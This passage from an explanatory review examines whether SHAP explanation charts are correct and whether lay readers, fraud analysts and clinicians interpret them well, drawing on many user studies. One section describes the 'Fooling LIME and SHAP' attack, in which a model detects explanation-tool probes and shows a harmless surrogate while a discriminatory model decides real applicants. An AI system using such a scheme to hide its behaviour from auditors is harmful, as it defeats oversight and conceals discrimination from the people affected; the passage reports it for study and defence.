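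A more extreme problem arises when features have precise values, such as an income to the nearest cent. If nobody else in the data shares any of the applicant's exact values, the conditional version gives every feature the same credit, whatever the model does. Software can avoid this by treating nearby values as equal, but someone then has to decide how close they must be.

For these reasons, Sundararajan and Najmi think that the uniqueness result for Shapley values, often cited in favour of SHAP, loses its meaning. The theorem gives one way to divide a total but does not determine which total to divide. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) still treats conditional, interventional and baseline SHAP as separate definitions, and *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) lists a slightly different set of three. A chart rarely makes clear which version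 produced it, and a non-expert would have little reason to ask.

### Hiding a feature on purpose

The way SHAP fills gaps also makes it possible to deceive people who use it to inspect a model. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) consider a lender that wants to use a discriminatory model and knows that customers or regulators will inspect it with explanation tools. These tools run the model on altered cases, and many of these are odd enough, such as a teenager with decades of credit history, that a program can learn to recognise them.

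The lender first makes altered copies of its own data and trains a detector to tell them from real cases. It then combines two models:

$$e(x)=\begin{cases}f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like a real case}\\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The discriminatory model $f$ makes the decisions for real applicants, but the explanation tool mostly gets answers from a harmless model, $\psi$. Its chart therefore describes a model that is rarely used to decide real applications.

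Slack and colleagues tested whether discriminatory models could be hidden from LIME and SHAP, using data about criminal defendants, crime in American communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. They report that the standard software could produce innocent-looking explanations for models that relied entirely on race or gender. In the loan test, the discriminatory model decided by gender alone, and the harmless model used to disguise it relied on loan payments as a share of income. A loan officer with such a chart would see a sensible reason that played no part in the decision.

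This attack requires deliberate deception, so it is not evidence that ordinary SHAP charts hide what a model uses. It matters most when a bank buys a model from a company that also supplies the explanations. Filling the gaps with realistic values should make the altered copies harder to detect, but that is the conditional approach, which credits features the model doesn't use. Researchers are still working on defences. *SHLIME* (2025) presents one meant to foil attacks on both LIME and SHAP, and uses the results from Slack and colleagues as its baseline.

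## Whether non-experts read the charts correctly

A chart that describes the model accurately helps only if the reader interprets it correctly. In most research on this, people study the explanation without the time limits common at work and then say what they think the model does. Catching a wrong prediction takes more than understanding the chart, but someone who misreads it will usually catch errors with it only by luck.

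### Understanding that shrinks when tested

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, asked people to play private lenders on an online platform. Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with a risk of default predicted by a model that used seven features. A cell was red if the feature raised the predicted risk from the average of 32%, and blue if the feature lowered it. Stronger shading meant a larger SHAP value, and hovering over a cell showed the number. Participants could also load other requests, or invent an applicant and see the prediction.

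The researchers were looking for an "illusion of explanatory depth", psychologists' finding that people think they understand how something works, such as a bicycle, until they have to explain it. So they asked participants to rate their understanding of the model several times on a scale from 1 to 7. A 4 meant they thought they knew which features mattered more than others, and a 7 meant they thought they knew the effect of each value and how features combined. Forty people from a university mailing list took part with a moderator present, and 107 crowd workers with degrees took part alone. Most people in both groups said they had no practical knowledge of AI.

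| Average self-rating, from 1 to 7 | With a moderator (40) | Alone online (107) |
|---|---|---|
| After studying predictions without explanations | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the SHAP table | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After a test of their understanding | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Six of the eight test questions asked which of five ranges the model's prediction for an applicant would fall into. The other two asked which of three applicants had the highest or lowest predicted risk. The moderated group averaged 2.85 correct answers and the online group, who worked alone, averaged 2.66, compared with about 1.9 for guessing. Both groups had learned something about the model, but less than they had thought. By the end, 63% of the moderated group and 72% of the online group rated their understanding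 lower than they had after exploring the table.

Having to explain the model made many people in the moderated group doubt themselves, and 48% lowered their rating at that point. Only 25% of the online group did, and that group's average rating hardly changed until people saw their results. The online group had also spent less time on the SHAP table (3.8 minutes, against 9.8 in the moderated group). Chromik and colleagues conclude that explaining the model to oneself corrects overconfidence only in people willing to put in the effort.

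The illusion began before participants saw any SHAP values. The online group rated its understanding at 4.33 after seeing only predictions, well above its final rating of 3.64. Ratings rose another 0.42 points after the explanations, but some of that increase could have come from spending longer with the table. Everyone who took the test had seen SHAP values, so the study cannot show whether the values improved people's real understanding as well as their sense of it.

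### From single cases to a general rule

Participants understood the explanations of individual loan requests but had trouble judging how far those explanations applied to other requests. The same income can have a different SHAP value for another applicant because its effect on the prediction may depend on the applicant's other features.

In an invented example, half of all applicants have a low income, half have missed payments, and the two are unrelated. A model gives a risk of 0.70 to applicants with both problems, 0.30 to those with only missed payments, and 0.10 to everyone else, so the average is 0.30. For an applicant with both problems, learning the income first raises the expected risk from 0.30 to 0.40, and learning it second raises it from 0.50 to 0.70:

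$$\phi_{\text{income}}=\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.40-0.30)+(0.70-0.50)\big]=0.15$$

| Applicant | Predicted risk | SHAP value of low income | Predicted risk with a higher income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income, missed payments | 0.70 | +0.15 | 0.30 |
| Low income, no missed payments | 0.10 | +0.05 | 0.10 |

A lender who sees only the chart for the applicant with missed payments might conclude that a low income adds 15 points of risk. In the chart for the applicant who always paid on time, the income bar is a third as long, even though income makes no difference to that prediction. No single chart shows that income matters only for people who miss payments.

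Six of the moderated participants thought aloud while they explored the table. All six realised that features interacted, but they often over- or underestimated how much. To remember what they had seen, some made up rules based on a few features. One such rule was that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk, which overlooked the effect of gender. Some assumed that a feature such as the number of dependants would always push the prediction in the same direction, and called the model illogical when it did not. Someone who checks new predictions against rules like these could easily reject a correct prediction.

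The 2021 study tested reasoning from single cases to the whole model. Later work found the same kind of mistake in the other direction.

### Reading in what the chart leaves out

In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues gave 200 British crowd workers four kinds of explanation for models that predicted the risk of a chronic disease. About 80% of the workers knew little or nothing about machine learning. For each explanation, they marked two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of the two.

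One of the explanations was a bar chart of how important each feature was to the model overall. It looked like a SHAP chart, but its bars did not show whether a feature raised or lowered the predicted risk, and they did not refer to any one person. Readers therefore could not use it to check whether raising someone's body mass index and insulin would raise their predicted risk, although they could check whether glucose was the most important feature.

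| Type of explanation | Judged the answerable statement correctly |
|---|---|
| Plot of how the prediction changes with two features | 85% |
| Bar chart of feature importance | 68% |
| Smallest change that would flip the prediction | 53% |
| The model itself, as an equation or a decision tree | 50% |

People did much worse on the statements that the explanations could not settle. They did best when the explanation showed the smallest change that would flip the prediction, with 39% correct. They did significantly worse with the bar chart and the two-feature plot, the two types they understood best and rated as easiest to understand. People chose "cannot infer" for about two of the eight statements, but it was correct for four.

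Among people who looked at the bar chart, those who wrongly thought it showed whether the statement was true were more confident than those who realized it did not. On the answerable statements, people who answered correctly were more confident than those who did not. Confidence is therefore a reasonable guide to whether readers have understood what is on the chart, but it is misleading about whether they have noticed what is missing.

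The comparison between types is less certain than the general pattern, because each type had its own statements and some may have been harder. People may also have answered from general knowledge, since most have heard that a high body mass index raises the risk of diabetes. That would still be a misreading, because they were asked what they could infer from the explanation, but the chart would not have been the source of the belief.

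### What the length of a bar means

Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, tested real SHAP charts on 94 members of the public and 69 medical students. The participants read about fictitious patients whose risk of cancer of the oesophagus or stomach was calculated by QCancer, a British prediction tool. Everyone saw SHAP charts for some patients. For the others, they saw explanations from a simpler method called Occlusion-1. Half the participants got these as charts and half as sentences.

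Occlusion-1 changes one feature to a normal value and measures how far the prediction moves. In the loan example, it would give low income a value of 0.40 for the applicant with missed payments, where SHAP gives 0.15. This shows what would happen if one thing changed, but the values no longer add up to the prediction. For example, a fictitious 65-year-old heavy smoker with difficulty swallowing had a predicted risk of 31.9%. Her six Occlusion-1 values add up to about 108 percentage points, because removing any one of several warning signs would have sharply lowered the predicted risk.

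Most participants could find the most important feature. 72% of the public and 86% of the students got it right for at least three of their four patients, counting five people who never did and whom the researchers then excluded. Participants then chose from four descriptions of what a feature's percentage meant. For SHAP, the estimated rates of correct answers were about 32% among the public and 24% among the students, neither clearly different from the 25% expected from guessing. For Occlusion-1, only the students did better than chance, at about 39%. The difference between the methods was not significant in either group.

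This happened even though a short explanation of the percentage had appeared beside every chart, one page earlier. The wording of the test may have contributed. The correct description of SHAP referred to "different configurations of values for other features", while one of the wrong ones was the much more natural "portion of the predicted risk associated with the feature". Someone who chose that wrong description would still know which bar was longest, but would misjudge how much the prediction depended on that feature.

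People felt that they understood the sentences better than the SHAP charts. On a scale from 0 to 10, the public rated their understanding at 6.55 for the sentences and 5.62 for the charts, and the students rated theirs at 6.73 and 6.18. Occlusion-1 charts had no clear advantage over SHAP charts on this measure, so the preference seems to have been mostly for words over bars, although Rago and colleagues did not test SHAP in words. People were no better at recognizing what the numbers meant when they read the sentences.

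### A chart that cardiologists liked

*Prescribing a dose of transparency* (Haas, Högemann and Thomas, June 2026) reports interviews with 12 cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist in Germany. The interviewees looked at a prototype that uses seven blood values to predict whether a patient's heart failure is about to worsen suddenly. They saw three explanations of the same prediction: a SHAP chart, a table of changes that would have lowered the risk, and a short rule.

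Twelve of the 15 people interviewed ranked the SHAP chart first. Seven of the 15 showed some confusion about it, for example about what the SHAP values meant, and one cardiologist said they did not know what a SHAP value was. So at least four people were confused by the chart and still ranked it first. A brief explanation cleared up the confusion about labels and units, and most then found the chart intuitive. They praised its colours, its bars and the quick overview it gave. The interviews recorded opinions of the chart and did not test whether people could use it to tell a good prediction from a bad one.

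The interviews also contain examples of three common misreadings. One is mistaking a contribution to the prediction for a cause of the illness. A cardiologist, looking at the table of changes, called NT-proBNP "the key driver" of the risk. The heart releases this substance under strain, and the cardiologist thought it made sense that lowering it would lower the risk. The internist pointed out that doctors cannot influence it directly. A high level is mainly a sign of the strain, which makes it useful for prediction but not a target for treatment.

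Another mistake is to treat the chart as advice on what to change. Four interviewees thought the SHAP chart could help them choose a treatment, and one of them said they would take it into account when setting doses. Even if the model had the causes right, the length of a SHAP bar would not show how much changing that feature would help. In the loan example, a higher income would cut the predicted risk by 0.40 for one applicant and by nothing for the other, and neither figure matches the bar. One cardiologist worried that the table of changes, too, might prompt someone to give a blood transfusion just to raise a patient's haemoglobin.

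People also take the chart as evidence that the prediction is right. When asked what they could learn from the chart about the prediction's accuracy, nine of the 15 participants responded favourably, although five were critical. Ten said the chart agreed with their own experience or judgment of the case. This agreement is weak evidence in the model's favour, since a model that relied on irrelevant information would deserve less trust. But a prediction can easily be wrong even when it is based on the blood value a cardiologist would look at first.

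Training in machine learning does not remove these problems. *Interpreting Interpretability*, a 2020 paper by Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues, studied data scientists and machine-learning engineers. According to Chromik and colleagues, these participants took the visual output of explanation tools at face value and did not use it effectively to find problems in the data or the model. Lack of technical knowledge therefore cannot be the only reason people accept what a chart shows.

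### Adding up the bars

People are at least good at working out what a model predicted from a SHAP chart. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 20 undergraduates to think aloud while they predicted an AI's answers from five features and an explanation. Some saw attributions, with bars pointing towards one answer or the other, while others saw only each feature's importance, without a direction.

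Everyone who saw attributions compared the bars on the two sides and chose the answer with more support. They usually looked only at the longest bars, and turned to the short ones when the two sides were nearly equal. When people saw importance scores that didn't show which answer each feature supported, their approaches varied. Some recalled earlier cases with similar values on the important features, and some guessed the missing directions and added up the scores. A few looked for patterns in the scores and ignored the feature values, which fails because a feature's importance depends on its value.

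A larger online experiment with 335 people, who each saw one type of explanation or none, gave similar results. The researchers fitted a model of each reasoning strategy to people's answers. Whenever attributions were shown, adding up the bars fitted best among the deliberate strategies. When people saw only importance scores, a strategy that ignored the explanation fitted best in 22% to 35% of sessions, depending on the dataset. These figures exclude the 14% of participants whose answers looked random. The researchers had also turned away 165 people, a third of those who tried, for failing a simple comprehension check, so the sample understood the charts better than ordinary users would.

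Participants in this experiment had to recover a hidden prediction, and adding up the bars works because SHAP values must sum to the gap between the prediction and the baseline. A loan officer can already see the prediction, so adding up the bars would only show them roughly how close the decision was. That could still be useful. In the study by Chen and colleagues described earlier, finely balanced LIME charts were more common when the AI was wrong, but participants rarely commented on the balance. The undergraduates in the *CoAX* study did pay attention to it, probably because their task required weighing one side against the other.

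The online experiment also suggests that people may be able to learn from single cases. Once the explanations were gone, people who had practised with them still generally predicted the AI's answers better than people who had never seen any. Unlike the lenders in the 2021 study, they had been shown the AI's answer after every practice case and had only five features to learn.

### When the explanation itself is wrong

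An explanation can also misrepresent the model, and a reader who does not notice may learn something false. Baer and colleagues tested how much this matters in their March 2026 experiment with highlighted charts, described earlier. The charts were wavy lines without labels, so participants could not rely on knowledge of the subject. They practised on 20 charts, learning the simulated AI's answer after each, and then predicted its answers for 20 more.

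| Overlap between the highlights and what the AI used | AI's answers predicted correctly | People who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The drop in accuracy between full overlap and 85% overlap could be due to chance, but people with 70% overlap did clearly worse on average than those with 85%, and reducing it further made little difference. With fully correct highlights, some people did very well while others stayed near 50%. With 70% overlap or less, nobody got more than 75% right. Moderately wrong explanations therefore stopped helping the people who would otherwise have understood them.

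The researchers did not ask people whether they thought the highlights were wrong, but people's descriptions of the AI's rule give some indication. With 55% overlap, 13 of 48 people described no pattern in the data, compared with six of 51 when the highlights were fully correct, so some may have realised that the highlights were not helping. But 33 of the 48 named the wrong pattern. So did 31 of the 51 who saw correct highlights, which suggests that mistaken accounts of the AI were common whether or not the explanation was at fault.

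Prior knowledge may make a bad explanation easier to spot. Baer and colleagues describe an experiment by Morrison and colleagues in which people identified birds with an AI's help. Explanations that did not fit the bird in the picture made people less accurate, particularly those who knew little about birds. In a similar experiment by Spitzer and colleagues on architectural styles, incorrect written explanations also made people worse at the task afterwards, when they no longer had the AI.

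These explanations plainly did not match a picture everyone could see. A wrong SHAP chart for a loan or a blood test is harder to recognise, because the reader can check whether the income on the screen is correct but cannot see how much the model relied on it. In a 2018 fraud-detection case study by Collaris and colleagues, cited by Chromik and colleagues, users did not question whether the explanations were valid, even when the researchers provoked them to.

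## Whether explanations help fraud analysts

Fraud review is closer to routine professional use of SHAP than most of the experiments so far. Analysts work through many transactions, each with named inputs and a risk score, and know from experience what fraud looks like.

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2024) describes how a large online retailer screens purchases for fraud. A model gives each purchase a score from 0 to 1000. Software approves purchases that score below 500 (82% of the total) and declines those above 617 (3%). Analysts review the ones in between, plus a few that other rules flag, so they mostly see purchases on which the model is unsure. If a fraudulent purchase scores 200, the software usually approves it without an analyst seeing a SHAP chart for it.

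A middling score is also not a clear prediction that an analyst can accept or reject, so overreliance is hard to define here. The retailer studies count the fraudulent purchases analysts catch and the legitimate ones they wrongly decline. The share of fraud caught is the closest available measure of how well analysts catch model errors.

### Students judging alerts

Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019) tested error-catching more directly in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*. Participants had to say whether each alert, meaning a positive prediction such as "this is fraud", was true or false. However, they were mainly students with some knowledge of machine learning, and they judged predictions about people's incomes and school grades rather than real fraud.

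In the first experiment, 102 undergraduates each judged ten alerts from a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000. They answered once after seeing the person's details and the model's confidence score, and again after also seeing a SHAP chart. They got 59% right before the chart and 61% after it. A statistical test ruled out a difference of five points or more, which is evidence that the effect was small. The two-point gain could have come from looking at each case twice.

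The second experiment used 13 features instead of five and had 57 participants, who saw charts for half their cases. It also found no significant effect on accuracy, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a large effect.

The charts changed how people reasoned. For one pupil, 11 of the 29 people who saw a chart mentioned the number of absences, compared with two of the 20 who saw no chart. In the first experiment, participants said they treated a sensible chart as evidence for the alert and mentally adjusted the model's score when the chart looked odd. Explanations are supposed to help in this way, but people were hardly any more accurate. Weerts and colleagues did not report separately how many false alerts people caught and how many true alerts they confirmed, so a change in one could have offset a change in the other.

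### Three analysts and a balanced sample

In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) tested explanations with three professional fraud analysts, using real purchases and a model already in service. The analysts worked first with the transaction data alone, then with the model's score added, and finally with an explanation as well. The explanation listed the six features that contributed most to the score, in red if they raised the risk and green if they lowered it.

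| What the analysts saw | Correct decisions | Fraud caught | Legitimate purchases declined | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 s |

The score made the analysts faster but less accurate, and SHAP seemed to recover most of the lost accuracy. The 8.7-point gain was not statistically significant. With 200 decisions in one condition and 300 in the other, a rough 95% interval runs from zero to 18 points. The stages always came in the same order, so the analysts also had more practice by the time they saw SHAP.

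LIME and TreeInterpreter, another feature-attribution method, gave similar results (58.6% and 56.5% correct). The methods often gave different reasons for the same score. On average, SHAP and LIME had only 41% of their six listed features in common.

The sample was unusual in that half of the purchases were fraudulent. Jesus and colleagues chose this balance, but the analysts still approved about 77% of purchases. If a share $r$ of purchases is fraudulent, then

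$$\text{accuracy}=r\times\text{fraud caught}+(1-r)\times(1-\text{legitimate purchases declined})$$

If the analysts behaved the same way at the retailer's real fraud rate among reviewed purchases, 15%, their accuracy would be about 77% with data only, 72% with the score and 80% with SHAP. SHAP would move from second place to first. This assumes that at the lower fraud rate they would still catch the same share of fraud and decline the same share of legitimate purchases, which may not be true.

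### The same analysts under more realistic conditions

Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the test with the same retailer and the same three analysts but with new purchases. They kept the real fraud rate of 15% and let analysts escalate a purchase to a senior colleague, as they can at work. They used 500 purchases per condition and asked about confidence in every condition. Two new conditions had sham explanations, one listing features picked at random and the other listing irrelevant details such as the last two digits of an IP address.

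The researchers also argued that accuracy was the wrong measure for a retailer, because approving fraud costs more than declining a good customer. By their estimates, declining a legitimate $100 order costs $80 on average: a 50% chance of losing the sale, plus a 10% chance of losing future business worth $300. Approving a fraudulent $100 order costs $300, including the refund, the lost goods and the risk of attracting more fraud. Their measure, percent dollar regret, is

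$$\text{regret}=\frac{0.8\times\text{value of legitimate orders declined}+3\times\text{value of fraud approved}}{4\times\text{value of all legitimate orders}}$$

The bottom line is the most the retailer could have earned, counting each customer's future business as three times the current order.

| What the analysts saw | Regret | Correct decisions | Fraud caught | Legitimate purchases declined | Average time |
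|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 79.2 s |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 51.3 s |
| Data, score and SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 67.3 s |
| Data, score and random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 56.3 s |
| Data, score and irrelevant details | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 62.2 s |

With SHAP, the analysts took 16 seconds longer per purchase than with the score alone, and their decisions did not improve. The score raised accuracy by almost six points but barely changed regret, because the analysts declined fewer good customers and caught about the same share of fraud.

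The share of fraud that analysts caught fell by 11 percentage points when they saw SHAP explanations alongside the score. Each condition had only about 75 fraudulent purchases, so the data are consistent with anything from a 27-point fall to a five-point rise, and the researchers found no significant difference. The share was also lower with LIME, TreeInterpreter and both sham explanations. The extra material may have distracted analysts from fraud. The explanation conditions also all came last, so the analysts may instead have become more willing to approve purchases as the experiment went on.

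Analysts became more confident when they were given the score, and again when they were given real explanations. They said they were sure of 12% of their decisions with data only and 24% with the score, and the figure was more than ten points higher still across the three real explanation methods. Practice could explain some of this increase, but confidence with the sham explanations, which analysts saw last, was about the same as with the score alone. Analysts evidently noticed when an explanation made no sense, so simply seeing a chart did not make them more confident. Yet their decisions were about as good with sham explanations as with real ones.

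In interviews afterwards, the analysts asked for more context, such as how the highlighted features had related to past decisions. They also wanted the screen to direct them to the relevant information based on the explanations, to save time.

### How much the new design changed the conclusion

Amarasinghe and colleagues describe their conclusion as drastically different from that of the 2021 study by Jesus and colleagues. The biggest difference was in the effect of the model's score, which lowered analysts' accuracy by 11 points in the first study and raised it by about six in the second. The results for explanations differed less. The first study found a promising but uncertain benefit, and the second did not find one. Amarasinghe and colleagues say the earlier team attributed a statistically significant gain in accuracy to explanations, but Jesus and colleagues reported that the gain over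 the score alone was not significant.

The artificial fraud rate does not explain why the benefit disappeared, because SHAP still beats the score alone by about seven points when the 2021 results are recalculated for 15% fraud. The option to escalate might explain it, or the original gain might have been chance. The new design clearly changed what counts as success. A retailer looking only at accuracy would have credited the model's score with a substantial improvement that made little difference to its losses.

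With only three analysts, the two studies provide little evidence about analysts elsewhere. Amarasinghe and colleagues checked that differences between the three did not explain the slowdown, but all three analysts worked with the same system and the same kind of fraud.

### Eight versions of SHAP

In April 2026, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues from Feedzai and the University of Porto published a much larger study, in which 37 people completed 3,735 case reviews. They compared eight versions of SHAP, which differ in how they fill in unknown inputs, with showing only the model's score. Feedzai researchers had also taken part in the 2021 and 2024 studies.

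The study is less about fraud than its abstract suggests. Its main results combine five datasets, covering card fraud, maternal health, German loans, home-equity credit and incomes. Only five of the 37 participants were professional analysts, and 25 already knew about Shapley values. For every dataset, most participants said they had no knowledge of the subject.

The study reports its results as odds ratios. The odds of a correct decision are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so someone who is right 80% of the time has odds of 0.80/0.20, or 4. An odds ratio compares the odds with an explanation to the odds without one:

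$$\text{odds ratio}=\frac{p_1/(1-p_1)}{p_0/(1-p_0)}$$

where $p_1$ is the chance of being right with the explanation and $p_0$ the chance without it. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference. A ratio of 1.19 would raise odds of 4 to 4.76, which is an accuracy of 82.6%, and a ratio of 0.76 would lower them to 3.04, or 75.2%. These were the highest and lowest accuracy results in the study.

A confidence ratio above 1 means that people tended to choose a higher confidence rating (weak, moderate or strong). The clarity ratios compare each version with the average explanation, because people could not rate the clarity of an explanation they had not seen. The 95% intervals in the table are calculated from the study's standard errors.

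| What replaces the unknown inputs | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 1.04 (0.71–1.52) | 1.20 (0.94–1.53) | 0.57 |
| Average values | 1.05 (0.71–1.55) | 1.49 (1.16–1.91) | 1.17 |
| Any value within a range, all equally likely | 0.84 (0.58–1.22) | 1.02 (0.79–1.31) | 0.79 |
| Values from randomly drawn cases | 0.76 (0.53–1.09) | 1.11 (0.87–1.42) | 1.18 |
| Values drawn separately for each feature | 1.19 (0.81–1.74) | 1.20 (0.92–1.56) | 1.52 |
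| Values from cases like this one (conditional) | 0.99 (0.68–1.44) | 1.58 (1.23–2.02) | 1.23 |
| Values from altered cases that get a different prediction | 1.02 (0.69–1.50) | 1.55 (1.20–2.00) | 1.25 |
| Values from cases with predictions in a chosen range | 0.79 (0.54–1.15) | 1.30 (1.02–1.65) | 0.68 |

No version reliably improved accuracy. Four of the odds ratios are above 1 and four are below, and all eight intervals are wide. For someone who is right 80% of the time, the interval for the best-scoring version runs from a loss of four percentage points to a gain of seven. The small average benefit in Haag's meta-analysis, equivalent to an odds ratio of about 1.05, lies inside every interval. The study therefore gives no evidence that SHAP helps, but it does not rule out a modest benefit.

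No version saved a significant amount of time either. The typical decision took 16% longer with the version that fills in zeros than with no explanation.

### Confidence and clarity

According to the abstract, explanations "consistently increased decision confidence". All eight ratios are above 1, which indicates an increase, but its size varies a great deal. If people without an explanation rated 40% of their decisions "strong", the conditional version would raise that to about 51%, while the version that draws equally likely values would leave it at about 40%. The evidence of an increase is clear for three versions and borderline for a fourth. All eight versions are also compared with the same group, so if that group's confidence was low by chance, every version would appear to raise confidence.

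The version that raised confidence the most was only somewhat clearer than average, and it was not the clearest. If people called the average explanation clear 70% of the time, they would call the version that draws each feature separately clear about 78% of the time, and the version that fills in zeros about 57% of the time.

Developers often use technical scores instead of experiments on people to choose between explanation methods. One such score removes the features an explanation ranks highest and measures how quickly the model becomes uncertain. Another measures whether a few features account for most of the explanation, on the assumption that short explanations are easier to follow. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues found that none of the scores they tested was associated with higher clarity or confidence. The version that fills in zeros did best on the feature-removal score, but people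 found it the most confusing. The version that concentrated its explanations on the fewest features was the second most confusing.

This is good evidence that the technical scores do not predict how people will react to a chart. It is weaker evidence on whether the scores predict which charts help people decide, because the analysis covered only clarity and confidence, and no version clearly improved decisions.

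### Whether this is automation bias

The researchers infer a severe risk of automation bias from the fact that people's confidence rose while their accuracy stayed flat. Direct evidence would be that people accepted more wrong predictions when they had an explanation. The published results don't separate right predictions from wrong ones, so they don't show whether this happened, and overreliance could have risen even though accuracy stayed flat.

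The closest result to evidence of automation bias from SHAP is that people decided correctly less often the further the model's score was from the truth, with an odds ratio of 0.19 per unit of error. Bad scores evidently misled people, but this figure covers all conditions, including the one without explanations. Evidence of automation bias from SHAP would be a steeper drop in accuracy with explanations than without them.

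The study also does not report whether explanations raised confidence mainly on correct decisions or on wrong ones. Higher confidence in a wrong decision would make analysts less likely to ask for a second opinion when they need one. People were less confident when the score was further from the truth (odds ratio 0.80) and when the model was uncertain (0.44), so their confidence was somewhat related to the difficulty of the case. But a three-point scale cannot show whether they were too confident in the first place, because "strong" does not correspond to a specific chance of being right.

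Oliveira e Silva and colleagues have released the record of all 3,735 reviews, including the decisions, confidence ratings and model predictions, so other researchers could run both comparisons. The data would be less useful for testing whether professionals respond differently. The five analysts were about as accurate as everyone else (odds ratio 0.94), but the interval runs from 0.66 to 1.34, and dividing their reviews among eight versions of SHAP would leave very few for each.

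## Whether explanations help clinicians

Medical experiments have recruited far more professionals than the fraud studies did, so they give a better idea of how domain experts respond to explanations. Few of them used SHAP, and the main one that did measured how far doctors accepted a model's advice, not whether they noticed when it was wrong. The experiments that deliberately gave clinicians wrong advice explained it without SHAP, using text, highlighted regions of an image, similar images or facts from the patient's history.

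### Accepting advice about transfusions

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision* (2025) reports an experiment with 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before surgery. They read short descriptions of patients, made a decision, saw a model's advice and decided again. The advice was either a result alone, a result with SHAP, or a result with SHAP and a clinical explanation. Every participant used all three versions, in varying order.

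| What the clinicians saw | Weight of advice | Trust score | Satisfaction score | Usability score, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result only | 0.50 | 25.7 | 18.6 | 60.3 |
| Result with SHAP | 0.61 | 28.9 | 27.0 | 68.5 |
| Result with SHAP and a clinical explanation | 0.73 | 31.0 | 31.9 | 72.7 |

The figures for weight of advice, trust and satisfaction are approximate because they combine the published averages for faculty, fellows and residents. Every measure rose at each step. The paper's main conclusion is that clinicians accepted more of the advice when it came with a clinical explanation than with either alternative.

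In a hypothetical example, a doctor plans to order two units of blood and the model recommends four. At these average weights, the doctor would order 3.0 units after seeing the result alone, 3.2 with SHAP, and about 3.5 with both SHAP and the clinical explanation. Adding the clinical explanation therefore brings the order closest to the right amount if the patient needs four units, but takes it furthest away if the patient needs two.

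The abstract gives no accuracy figures and no separate results for wrong advice, so the rise in acceptance is not evidence that SHAP helped anyone catch an error.

Among clinicians from surgical departments, trust also rose without a clear change in behaviour. Their trust score rose from 25.1 with the result alone to 30.9 with the full explanation, and their usability score rose from 57.9 to 69.1. Their weight of advice rose from 0.48 to 0.58, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.67), while that of emergency clinicians rose from 0.43 to 0.83. These subgroups were small, but a hospital relying only on its surgeons' ratings would have expected their decisions to change more.

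Other studies of clinicians have the same limitation. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the advice was correct, so anyone who accepted more of it would automatically become more accurate. The paper acknowledges that wrong advice could impair people's performance.

*Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* reports how ten clinicians rated three ways of explaining a model that predicts whether COVID-19 patients need to go to hospital: SHAP, a Bayesian network and AraucanaXAI, which explains a prediction with a small decision tree. Such ratings help a designer choose between formats, but they don't show whether clinicians understand the explanations. The cardiologists interviewed by Haas and colleagues preferred the SHAP chart even though some of them misunderstood it. Wysocki and colleagues (2022) found that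 healthcare professionals generally welcomed explanations as a safety mechanism, but a significant group showed confirmation bias.

### Wrong advice about antidepressants

*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) tested how clinicians respond to both right and wrong advice. In August 2019, the researchers asked 220 American clinicians, 195 of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for fictitious patients. Each clinician judged five cases alone and 12 with a recommendation. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves instead of using a real model, and made eight right and four wrong. They told participants that each recommendation came from a different model, to keep them from forming a general view of the model's accuracy.

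Five experts in psychopharmacology had rated 24 drugs for each patient as a best choice (1), a fair choice (0.5) or the worst choice (0). Right recommendations were drugs that scored 1, and wrong ones were drugs that scored 0. One wrong recommendation was venlafaxine for a patient with a history of heart disease caused by high blood pressure.

The feature-based explanation, the closest to SHAP, listed four aspects of the patient's history that had supposedly contributed to the prediction. The heuristic explanation gave experts' rules of thumb, such as preferring a sedating drug for a patient with insomnia. A placebo explanation consisted only of a statement that the recommendation used the patient's diagnostic codes. Clinicians working alone scored 0.357 on average.

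| What came with the recommendation | Score when it was right | Score when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo explanation | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Feature-based explanation | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Heuristic explanation | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Clinicians did worst when a wrong recommendation came with a feature-based explanation, and this was the only combination that scored significantly below clinicians working alone. But part of that gap comes from the wrong recommendation itself, as the row without an explanation shows:

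$$0.357-0.262=\underbrace{(0.357-0.298)}_{\text{recommendation: }0.059}+\underbrace{(0.298-0.262)}_{\text{explanation: }0.036}$$

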